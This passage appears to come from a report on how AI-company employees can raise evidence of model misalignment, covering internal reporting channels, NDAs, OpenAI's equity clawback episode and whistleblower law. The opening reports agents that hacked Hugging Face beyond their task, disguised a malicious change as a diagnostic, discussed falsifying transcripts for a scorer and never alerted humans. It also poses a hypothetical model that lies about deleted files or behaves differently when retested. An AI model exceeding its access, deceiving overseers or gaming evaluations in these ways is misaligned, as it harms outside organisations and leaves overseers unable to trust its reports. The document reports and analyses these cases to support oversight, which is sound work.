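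Early accounts of the Hugging Face attack were also fairly benign. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, said in Fortune (2026) that the attack showed no sign of scheming or of an attempt to mislead users. OpenAI said that its models had only been trying to solve the test. A week later, Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who had helped write its technical analysis, said in Fortune (2026) that the agent had been mapping out what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things".

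The METR and Redwood investigation, published in August, complicated this reading. The investigators checked between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs of what the agents thought they were allowed to do. They found strong evidence that agents often recognised they were going beyond the task, and no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of it. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope and added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which one did.

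Part of the benign explanation still holds. Whenever the investigators saw agents discuss falsifying their transcripts, the target was the automatic scorer, and reasoning about hiding from people was rare and weak. But one agent disguised a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository as a routine diagnostic.

OpenAI accepted the word "misaligned" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but its technical report calls the attack "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario", meaning a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. OpenAI's own evidence makes the scenario look less unusual. The May episodes also began with impossible tasks, and OpenAI concedes that, at the scale of its training, faults make it hard to ensure that every task is solvable. In one of the training runs behind the main model, attempts to probe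 systems outside the task became more frequent, and some earned rewards.

A faulty test can therefore still reveal misaligned behaviour. The faults explain why the agents looked for another way to succeed, but the agents' reasoning shows they knew they were exceeding their limits. The researcher's manager could be right that a flaw in the test led the model to lie, and the model might still lie whenever a real task went wrong in a similar way.

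Deciding whether a behaviour is an outlier or part of a pattern takes more work than one employee can do. METR wants investigators to ask whether agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. The August investigation left both questions out, yet three specialists spent six days at OpenAI, used about $400,000 in computing credits, and substantially revised their findings as they received more data. They still called their answers preliminary. If employees had to be certain before they reported, few could report anything before a launch.

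### Whether colleagues would be persuaded

Good evidence may still fail to convince the people who have to act on it. Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, argued this in a 2024 essay, *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* He imagined a company that catches its model trying to escape. Some colleagues would be alarmed, but others who already doubted such dangers could reply that models sometimes do strange things and that this one was probably imitating stories about AIs that escape. Bayes' rule shows how these colleagues could reasonably remain unconvinced, given their initial beliefs. With the invented numbers used above, two independent signs raise the researcher's estimate from 2% to 75%, but they raise the estimate of a colleague who starts at 0.01% only to about 1.4%. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown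 is not an option* adds that a company might be justified in continuing to use such a model if doing so greatly reduced the danger from other AI systems.

The pauses of 2026 are partial evidence against Shlegeris's view. OpenAI shut down the model behind the attack and others derived from it, and in late August it was still pausing some work and delaying Astra, its next flagship, as Axios reported. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day its review found possible internet access. It also temporarily halted some training, according to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

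But these pauses came after models had broken into other organisations' systems, whereas Shlegeris was asking about an attempt that the company catches in time. The alert of 27 June is closer to his scenario, and on-call staff let that test continue. The match is imperfect, because nobody had put the full case to OpenAI's leaders. However, OpenAI did suspend its own staff's access to the long-horizon model over behaviour that had done no reported damage outside the company.

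The cases also differ in how much the company stood to lose by stopping. The model that drove the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that few employees used and that OpenAI never meant to sell. Astra was a commercial product, which OpenAI delayed but released in September. The researcher's model is due to launch in three weeks, so her colleagues would have more to lose by believing her than OpenAI had when it restricted access to its prototype.

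## Reporting inside the company: managers, safety committees and boards

The researcher's manager may be right that the model's false account is an artefact, but his opinion is final unless she takes the matter further. Several people above him could delay the launch, but each would lose something by doing so, and most will hear about the transcript only if someone below them chooses to pass it on.

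### From the manager to the board

The manager decides whether anyone spends time on the transcript. He probably knows the test well, so he is a good judge of whether it is faulty. But if he is responsible for the launch date, he will have to explain any delay, and if his team built the test, he may have to admit it was a bad one. He can end the matter by leaving it out of his next report, and nobody above him will know that he made a decision. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026), revised in January, tells managers to take concerns seriously and escalate them promptly, but if a manager doesn't, only the researcher is likely to notice.

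Researchers on another safety team can repeat the test with a repaired tool or an earlier model. They have less at stake in the launch, but they usually can't delay it, and they depend on the company's executives for staff and computing power. A concern can stop with them because nobody has time to investigate it, or because each person assumes someone else is investigating. OpenAI's early sightings of the agents' message boards did not reach the leaders who could have connected them in time.

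Before a release, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, examines the evidence on the model's dangers. Under the 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, the panel makes recommendations and the executives decide. At Anthropic, one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves such decisions. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the same officer receives reports that the company has broken the policy. An employee who thinks a release broke the rules could therefore be complaining to the person who approved it, although Anthropic lets her choose another recipient. A panel or officer can also miss a concern because the summary of test results lists one artefact and no open problems, which gives them no reason to ask for the transcript.

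Executives can order a delay, but they have to weigh it against lost revenue and the progress of competitors. They may also have told customers and investors when to expect the model. They can stop a concern from going further because they disagree with it, or because they would rather nobody discussed it. Unnamed OpenAI employees alleged the second motive in the German wiki case, and the company disputed their account.

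The board can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. Its directors are less attached to a launch date, but some may hold shares or represent investors, and they learn about the company mainly from the executives they supervise. Employees sometimes get to speak to directors. In 2024 OpenAI said it held regular question-and-answer sessions with its board, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. An employee who raises a transcript at such a session gives up anonymity, and a director without technical training would probably refer the question back to the executives.

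An anonymous line lets an employee report a concern without going through her manager, and California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to provide one. OpenAI has run its Integrity Line since April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). But somebody who understands the test still has to assess the report. OpenAI's Compliance team, which manages the line, reviews safety concerns with "relevant subject matter experts", who for this transcript may be the manager and the people who built the test. OpenAI promises to check for conflicts of interest before it assigns a report of misconduct, but its policy contains no such promise for safety concerns. Anonymity may not protect the researcher much, since few people have read the transcript and she has already complained about it to one of them.

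### What the written policies promise

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published policies that employees can use to report safety problems. The policies differ most in what employees may report.

| | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company | Anthropic staff |
| What they may report | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that a model could cause harm | Possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
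| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes |
| Who handles a report | Compliance, with subject experts for safety concerns | The Responsible Scaling Officer or an executive who does not report to that officer; at least one director if the report concerns the officer's conduct |
| When the board hears | When Compliance thinks it appropriate | Every quarter, and promptly if the company confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk |

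The transcript easily fits OpenAI's policy, which gives gaps in alignment and misleading outputs that could cause harm as examples of safety concerns. The researcher needs only a reasonable belief that the concern deserves further attention, not a belief that the model is misaligned. Her estimate of 20% should be enough.

The researcher gets fairly little in return. Compliance and its experts ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may conclude that this is already happening and end the review, or they may take the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation. Nobody has to repeat the test, and the researcher has no right to put her case to the committee herself. OpenAI also asks employees who disagree with a decision to consider whether the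 people who made it had good intentions and sound reasons. If they did, the company says, disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong.

Timing is another weakness. OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. It sets no deadline for safety concerns and promises only to tell the employee when the review is over. Even if the 30-day limit applied, an employee who raised a concern three weeks before a launch might not get an update until nine days after it.

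To use Anthropic's anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the researcher would have to connect the transcript to a breach. A model that lies about deleted files does not by itself show that the company has broken any commitment. However, Anthropic has promised to describe its models' behavioural tendencies in its Risk Reports, which set out the dangers of its models and how the company manages them. If the transcript is strong evidence and a Risk Report covering the model omits it, she has a better argument. She could also raise the transcript without alleging a breach. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists a general forum for safety concerns and an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, alongside the anonymous channel.

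Anthropic gives its board more regular information than OpenAI promises to. Directors receive quarterly updates on reports of possible breaches, whether or not the company has substantiated them. But these updates are about 91 days apart, so if the launch date is unrelated to the board's calendar, the chance that one falls within the three weeks before launch is only about 23%. The company must confirm both the breach and a material safety risk before the board gets an earlier warning.

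Anthropic has changed its policy quickly. When it first published its procedure for reporting breaches in December 2025, complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer went to the company's president. The officer was then Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a nonprofit that supports insiders and campaigns for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Under the July 2026 version, such complaints go to at least one director, who is less likely than the president to depend on the officer's goodwill. A revision that Anthropic (2026) posted in March also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach, which suits someone who is only 20% sure.

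In July 2026 Anthropic also narrowed access to its complete Risk Reports. It had promised to show them to all staff with regular security clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, while the rest see a version with a few redactions. Anthropic says some information is sensitive enough to need tighter control as the company grows. As a result, fewer people can check whether a report leaves out something they have seen.

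Outsiders know much less about the other companies. In January 2026, AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as companies that had not published their whistleblowing policies. All three acknowledge having one, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*, a page that rates how open companies are about their reporting systems. In a July 2025 questionnaire, xAI said its policy applied only to its own employees, which would exclude contractors (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025)). AIWI does not rate Microsoft. Employees of these companies can presumably read their own company's policy, but they can't easily compare it with a competitor's before taking the job, and outsiders can't check who investigates a report or whether it can reach the board.

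A company may promise in its policy not to retaliate, but AIWI warns that such a promise does not usually give an employee a right she can enforce in court. Most American technology workers are employed at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason unless a law or contract prevents it. *Call on AI Companies*, the announcement of AIWI's 2025 campaign, explains that if an employee reports a breach of the company's own safety policy and no law covers the breach, she is protected only if the company has written enforceable rights into its policy.

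### Outside assessments and surveys of staff

AIWI compared OpenAI's three-page policy from 2024 with international guidelines and the EU's whistleblowing directive, and made 13 recommendations. It found that OpenAI's 13-page revision met eight of them fully or in part, including three of the five it considered critical. AIWI called the revised policy the most comprehensive at any frontier developer. AIWI had sent OpenAI its findings beforehand, but OpenAI said it was already revising the policy, so it is unclear how much the findings influenced the revision.

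One improvement is that compliance now coordinates OpenAI's reporting process. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had criticised the company for routing reports through its legal team, which would also have to defend it against them. AIWI could not tell how independent compliance is of the company's lawyers and executives. It also found no way to appeal to the board's safety committee and no published figures on what happens to reports. AIWI assessed only the document, so a company that handles reports well but describes the process badly would do poorly.

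Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks in which 12 companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The median for governance, which includes board oversight and the company's attitude to risk, was 20%. A company that adopted the group's best commitment on each governance criterion would have scored 75%, so much of what was missing from a typical framework already appeared in others.

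Some of the governance scores help show where a concern could stall inside a company. Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior executive dedicated to risk, while the median company scored zero. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. An internal auditor would be someone outside the safety and product teams with a reason to ask for the transcript. Stelling and colleagues also criticise phrases such as "as appropriate", because outsiders cannot tell when a company has broken a commitment that contains them. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy uses the same phrase to describe when a safety concern goes to the board's committee. The scores measure written commitments, not whether companies keep them. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its 34% applies to an older version.

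The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. One of its 33 indicators covers whistleblowing policies and is based partly on companies' own reports. In answers published in November 2025, OpenAI said its policy was public, Anthropic and xAI said theirs were not, and the Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). Anthropic published its procedure the following month.

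The index also looks at how companies have treated people who spoke up. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) describes repeated conflicts at Google between managers and employees who raised ethical or scientific objections. It found no new public reports of whistleblowing or retaliation at OpenAI between summer and November 2025. That finding predates the dismissals of October 2026.

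Few assessments capture what employees think of the channels. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders for its campaign and reports that a large share did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. One expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said that managers would automatically learn if someone had taken training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or how it chose them, so the interviews are evidence that some insiders have these fears, but not of how common the fears are.

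In 2026 AIWI began a larger survey, developed with Coventry University, of staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI, Meta and xAI. AIWI asks what concerns they have, what stops them from raising those concerns and which channels they would use. Respondents stay anonymous and do not have to name their employer. To exclude impostors, AIWI controls where it recruits, asks questions that only industry insiders should be able to answer, and removes inconsistent responses. These checks can't correct for who chooses to take part. Employees with a grievance may be more willing to respond to a whistleblowing charity, while the most frightened may avoid it. AIWI has also said that it won't compare companies, so employees won't learn from the survey whether their own employer's channel is better than most.

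### Two warnings and OpenAI's board

Conflicting reports about a letter to OpenAI's board show how hard it is to establish what a board knew. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Five days later Reuters reported, citing two unnamed sources, that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal to warn of a powerful discovery that could threaten humanity. Reuters had not seen the letter, and a person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board had never received a letter about such a breakthrough.

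It is unclear from the public record whether the researchers' letter, a technical warning, reached the directors. It may have stopped somewhere along the way, or the story may have been wrong. In any case, the dismissal does not prove that a safety warning worked, because the board gave a different reason for it. The reported warning was also about what a system could do, and there is no public evidence that the system had deceived anyone.

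Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that after the board fired Altman, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he returned. He was back within five days, and most of the old board left. Employees held shares that could be worth millions of dollars if the company kept growing. A director who receives the researcher's transcript today may have the authority to stop a launch, but would have to consider whether the staff would accept that decision.

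The second episode began in late 2022, when Microsoft was preparing a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. The two companies had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve the release of the most powerful models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. He also said the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the test. Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, and Platformer noted at the time that Microsoft denied the claim.

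Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, gave a fuller account in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Altman. She reports that Microsoft did test GPT-4 in India without approval, and that OpenAI's independent directors heard about it by accident. An employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting of about six hours in which no executive had mentioned the test.

If Hagey's account is right, the formal safeguards failed twice, since Microsoft bypassed the committee and OpenAI's executives did not tell the board. An employee with no official role in the matter told a director. This is good evidence that insiders can correct what a board hears, but it depended on the employee meeting the director in a hallway and assuming the director already knew. The episode also concerned a skipped approval, which is much easier to explain to a director than a disputed transcript.

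### Whether to go inside first

The strongest reason to start inside is that the company can find out quickly whether the researcher is right. Her colleagues have the model, the test and the earlier models for comparison, and could repeat the test within days. A government agency would have to obtain all of these first. OpenAI similarly says in its policy that people need a lot of context to evaluate safety concerns. A false alarm also does little harm when it is reported inside, because nothing confidential has left the company.

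Some evidence from other industries suggests that internal reporting helps. A 2020 study at George Washington University analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. According to AIWI's summary, companies with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and fewer serious lawsuits. The reports may not have caused this, since well-run companies may both encourage reporting and break fewer laws.

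An internal report identifies the person who made it and gives the people responsible for the problem time to prepare. They can restrict her access to transcripts, rewrite the test or start building a case for dismissing her. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers, who must act in the company's interest. AIWI takes a more moderate view and recommends that employees get independent legal advice before escalating a serious concern.

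AIWI reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. Most people report internally first, so this figure alone doesn't show that doing so is riskier. In the SEC's 2021 data, 75% of successful whistleblowers had reported internally first. If the same share applied to all whistleblowers, those who reported internally first would have suffered retaliation at about six times the rate of the others. If the true share were 90%, the ratio would be about two, and if it were 95%, there would be no difference. Successful whistleblowers may not be typical, so the figures support some extra risk from reporting internally but don't show how large it is. Some difference is likely, because a company can't punish someone for a confidential report to a regulator if it never learns of the report.

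The danger of warning the people responsible also depends on what they have done. In a fraud case, an internal report may reach the person who committed the fraud. In the transcript example, nobody at the company has done anything wrong yet. Although the manager has a reason to protect the launch, he isn't hiding a crime and may be as keen as the researcher to avoid releasing a model that lies. So the argument against reporting internally first is weaker for misalignment evidence than for misconduct.

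The case for bypassing a manager is stronger if someone conceals the evidence. Suppose a researcher learns that her manager has falsely told the Safety Advisory Group that the model passed every test. She would then be reporting him as well as the model, and telling him first would let him change the record. At OpenAI, she could report the false statement to Compliance as possible misconduct, and Compliance would check for conflicts of interest and investigate the facts. At Anthropic, she could report to an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

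A model that can reach staff machines, as OpenAI's long-horizon model could, might open a shared folder, read a report about its own behaviour, and act differently when someone repeats the test. It is safer for the researcher to keep the report, and the details of any new test, on systems that the model can't reach.

As things stand, she has good reason to start inside the company, as long as the process doesn't use up her three weeks. On the first day, she could send the transcript to her manager and another safety team, with her estimate and the results of her quickest checks. If nobody has arranged to repeat the test by the end of the first week, she could go to Compliance at OpenAI and ask for the Safety Advisory Group to see the transcript before it reviews the launch. At Anthropic, she could use the general safety forum and ask informally whether omitting the transcript from a Risk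 Report would be a breach. Writing to several people makes it harder for any one of them to let the matter drop unnoticed.

If she wants an independent opinion before going further, she could use Third Opinion, an AIWI service that lets insiders ask outside experts questions anonymously and without revealing confidential information. An expert could tell her whether a broken tool commonly produces false accounts like this one, but probably not whether it did so here.

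If nobody will tell her by the third week whether the people approving the launch have seen the transcript, she has much less reason to keep waiting. The company could have checked her claim faster than anyone else and has chosen not to. OpenAI tells its staff that they may report to an outside authority at any time without telling the company first, so she can do that while the internal review is still open.

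## Nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements

The contracts the researcher signed when she joined the company, and any she signs when she leaves, partly determine what she can safely say about her concern outside it. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been making departing staff choose between equity they had already earned and the freedom to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped that demand within a week, but its staff still owe it confidentiality, and the law only partly limits such contracts.

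### Two contracts and three statements

A nondisclosure agreement, or NDA, is a contract not to reveal confidential information. It usually stops applying to a fact once the fact has legitimately become public. A non-disparagement agreement is a contract not to criticize the company, even using public facts. A true statement can breach it, whereas truth is a defence to defamation.

Suppose the researcher has left the company and makes three statements. First, she explains how the company set the rewards when it trained its latest model. Second, she says that in an unpublished safety test, the model deleted log files and denied it. Third, she says the company was reckless to release an earlier model before publishing the safety report it had promised. The dates of the release and the report are both public.

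| Statement | Does an NDA forbid it? | Does a non-disparagement agreement forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| The training method | Yes | Not unless it also reflects badly on the company |
| The safety test result | Yes, while the result is unpublished | Yes, if it harms the company's reputation |
| Criticism based on public facts | No | Yes |

Both contracts can block the statement about the test, which is the one that contains misalignment evidence. If the company later publishes the result, the NDA no longer prevents her from discussing it, but a non-disparagement agreement would still stop her from calling the company careless.

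A contract can define these categories more broadly. The exit papers that OpenAI (2024) gave a departing employee defined confidential information to include the company's policies, staffing, practices and even "philosophies". A former employee could arguably have breached those terms by saying how many people worked on safety.

### How OpenAI tied silence to equity

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, which are share-like stakes in the company. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a quarter of a grant normally vested after one year and the rest in monthly instalments over the next three. Vox reported that staff often received most of their expected pay this way and tended to assume that the company could not take back vested equity, just as it could not take back salary it had already paid.

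Under the same agreement, an employee who left had 60 days to sign a general release of claims in a form acceptable to the company. If she didn't, the company would cut her units to zero, including the vested ones. A general release is ordinarily a promise not to sue over past events, so an employee who read this clause when she joined had little reason to expect a ban on criticism.

OpenAI's exit papers included a letter reminding the employee of the 60-day limit and a release that was void unless she signed it within seven days. In return for signing, she kept only the units that had already vested. The release banned her indefinitely from making disparaging statements "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation" to anyone outside the company. She also gave up many legal claims, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing.

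A former OpenAI employee who signed the agreement had to keep its terms secret "now and forever". She could tell her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, but if one of them told anyone else, she was liable. If OpenAI proved that she had breached the agreement, it could recover her equity and its legal fees. Kelsey Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that even acknowledging the agreement's existence was a breach. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether a former employee was silent because she had no complaints or because she had signed.

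OpenAI resisted requests for more time. One employee asked for an extra week to review the papers, and a company representative replied that the release required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was warned that not signing "could impact your equity". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

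When one former employee refused the first agreement and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its argument. It told him that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales a private company arranges so that staff can turn their equity into cash. The 2023 agreement let the company decide who could take part. If he refused, he would keep units worth a great deal on paper but have no assurance that he could ever sell them.

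The agreement gave OpenAI other ways to put pressure on former staff. It could buy out a departed employee's units at fair market value whenever it chose, and the employee would then miss any later rise in the units' price. It could also remove a member and cancel all of that person's units if it decided in good faith that keeping them would be "materially adverse" to its interests. These clauses have ordinary business uses, but a former employee considering whether to criticise the company would have had to worry about them.

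### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's retreat

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later described the test of Bing in India, refused to sign. He had worked on governance and safety at OpenAI for two years and announced his resignation in April 2024 on the online forum LessWrong. On 11 May he added that the equity he had given up was about 85% of his family's net worth. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, news outlets estimated its value at $1.7 million to $2 million. If both figures are right, his family would have had roughly $300,000 to $350,000 left.

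Kokotajlo said he wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company, although he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. His refusal cost him money but preserved his right to make the third of the three statements. It did not free him to reveal what he had seen, because he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

Piper's first report appeared on 17 May. She later said that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Sam Altman wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He apologised for it and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

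On 22 May Vox published a second report, based on hundreds of pages of company documents, that cast doubt on this account. Altman had signed the 2023 agreement as chief executive. Jason Kwon, then the company's general counsel, had signed the letter that gave the 60-day limit, and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had signed the release. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

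Altman's signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause, which was one paragraph in an agreement more than 50 pages long. But the clause dealt with the cancellation of equity, which he said he hadn't known about. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether his statement contradicted the document. His other claim, that the company never took anyone's vested equity, is compatible with everything Vox published. Vox reported that most former employees gave in to the threat, so OpenAI may not have needed to carry it out.

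After Altman's apology, OpenAI also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from the ones they had signed, except where the company had also agreed not to criticise the employee. In a memo to former staff on 23 May, which CNBC saw, the company confirmed that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not the person had signed. That would include Kokotajlo's units.

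It is unclear how many people the release covered. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that it freed "a majority" of past employees. AIWI cites a LessWrong post estimating that more than 500 people may have signed, but knows of only five who have publicly said that OpenAI released them. The low count is weak evidence of a narrow release, since most people who received the memo had no particular reason to announce it.

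### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In June 2024 one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about the company's contracts. Their lawyers then wrote to the SEC's chair on 1 July. The Washington Post obtained the letter from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley and made it public that month in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*.

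In an August letter, lawmakers quoted the whistleblowers' four main allegations about OpenAI's agreements (U.S. Senate, 2024). The whistleblowers alleged that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, and that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that the agreements were secret even though they contained violations of securities law, and that employees had to give up the financial awards Congress created to encourage whistleblowers.

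The exit papers that Vox published only partly match these allegations. The release barred the employee from disclosing confidential information without the chief operating officer's written consent. But under another paragraph, nothing in the release stopped the employee from giving information to a state or federal agency. A lawyer would probably conclude that this exception prevailed, but an employee with seven days to decide whether to sign might not, especially as the confidentiality paragraph did not mention the exception. The complaint also covered other contracts, whose terms may have been stricter.

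The release required the employee to waive any monetary recovery if an agency pursued claims on her behalf. The SEC pays whistleblower awards out of penalties it has collected, so OpenAI could have argued that the waiver didn't apply to them. But a former employee could just as easily have read the waiver to mean that she would get nothing for reporting.

Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for the whistleblowers, told the Post that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not establish whether it had opened an investigation. On 1 August Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023, and how many employees had asked its permission to give information to federal authorities. AIWI's account, which runs into 2026, records no publicly disclosed action by the SEC. The SEC can investigate and close a case without announcing it, so the lack of disclosed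 action doesn't show that it found the contracts lawful. AI companies have no public ruling on these contracts to guide them.

The SEC has punished other companies over similar terms. In its first such case, in 2015, it sanctioned the engineering company KBR, even though KBR had agreed to correct its wording and contact employees who had signed. By that standard, OpenAI's promise to change its paperwork would not by itself have ruled out a penalty. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan agreed to pay $18 million over agreements that restricted what its clients could disclose.

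### What the law already forbids

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The researcher's transcript would probably fall outside the rule if it showed only a model lying about deleted files. But if the company had told investors that the same model had passed every honesty test, the transcript would be evidence of a possible securities violation. The rule doesn't cover reports to the press, the public or most other agencies.

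A company can sue an employee for revealing a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A training method is a typical example, and an unpublished transcript might also qualify. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives an employee or contractor immunity under federal and state trade secret law if she discloses the secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She can also include it in a court filing made under seal.

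The researcher would lose this immunity if she gave the transcript to a journalist. She might not have it even if she gave the transcript to an official, because she needs to suspect a violation of law, and a company doesn't necessarily break the law when its model lies. The immunity applies to claims under trade secret law, so it is less certain to defeat a claim for breach of contract. It also doesn't stop the company from firing her.

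California, where OpenAI's exit papers placed any dispute, goes further in some respects. Since 2022 the state has prohibited separation agreements that stop an employee from disclosing workplace acts that are unlawful or that she has reasonable cause to believe are unlawful. The employer must also give her at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's seven-day deadline could have met this minimum, since a week without a public holiday has five business days. An older California statute forbids company rules that stop staff from reporting suspected violations to the government. As Bullock and Arnold point out, it protects only disclosures about violations of law. SB 53 has its own ban on gagging rules and covers some dangers that are not illegal.

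None of these older laws clearly protects the third statement, the criticism based on public facts, unless the conduct she criticises may be unlawful. Federal labour law lets many non-managerial employees speak together about their working conditions, and OpenAI's exit papers made an exception for this right. But a complaint that the company released a model too early may not count as one about working conditions.

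A contract can also deter people from speaking out even if a court would refuse to enforce it. Bullock and Arnold think that a company might well lose if it tried to enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower, but that the threat of a lawsuit could still keep her quiet. A hypothetical employee who sees a 10% chance of losing $2 million in vested equity faces an expected loss of $200,000. Under OpenAI's release, a dispute would have gone to private arbitration, where the loser would normally have had to pay the winner's legal fees.

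### The companies' interest in secrecy

AI companies have legitimate reasons to keep much of their work confidential. A competitor that learned a training method would benefit from research it had not paid for. Bullock and Arnold warn that an overly broad whistleblower law could let disgruntled employees give important technical secrets to competitors with impunity.

Disclosure can also endanger the public. An employee who wants to show that a model will help with cyberattacks might publish the prompts that get past its safeguards, which attackers could then use. Publishing details of a dangerous biological test could be worse, because nobody can withdraw them afterward. Even a training method could do harm if it helped a less careful developer build a more capable model.

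These arguments support an NDA, but not a ban on criticism based on public facts, which are no longer secret. Defamation law already gives companies some protection from false accusations, so a better defence of the ban is that an employee can freely accept money in exchange for silence, and that a mutual promise also protects her own reputation. This defence doesn't fit OpenAI's standard exit papers, because the company offered employees only what they had already earned. Even a fairly priced deal can leave the public worse off, because people who might have needed the warning had no say in it.

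Limiting who can receive safety reports can protect secrets while still allowing the reports. Bullock and Arnold favour the approach of a federal bill that would protect reports made to government officials or within the company about substantial and specific dangers. The researcher could give an official her whole transcript without exposing it to competitors. They acknowledge that this approach would leave out disclosures to journalists and watchdog groups, and probably reports of highly speculative future harms. It also works only if the official can understand the transcript and act on it.

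The 2024 "right to warn" letter asked companies to go further and promise not to retaliate against staff who share confidential information about risks. A company that made this promise would have to trust its employees to leave out dangerous details. In the transcript example, the researcher could describe the false account and the test conditions without revealing how the company trained the model. But someone warning about a flaw in a model's safeguards might find it much harder to prove the flaw without showing how to exploit it.

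A law can also make contractual waivers unenforceable, so that employees keep their right to report no matter what they sign. Bullock and Arnold think this is important because OpenAI's promises in 2024 didn't change the law, and any other developer could still offer its staff a similar contract.

### Contracts since 2024

OpenAI told senators in a letter on 31 July 2024 that it had voided the non-disparagement terms of all current and former employees. That sounds broader than its promise in May, which left out mutual agreements, and it is unclear whether those agreements had since lapsed. OpenAI also said that its employee handbook allowed staff to report to any government agency. The lawmakers who wrote to Altman in August asked whether the handbook or an employment contract would govern if the two conflicted.

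David Robinson publicly criticized OpenAI after he resigned in 2026, which is consistent with the company's promise. But employees can still lose their jobs for breaking confidentiality rules. That October, OpenAI dismissed three researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

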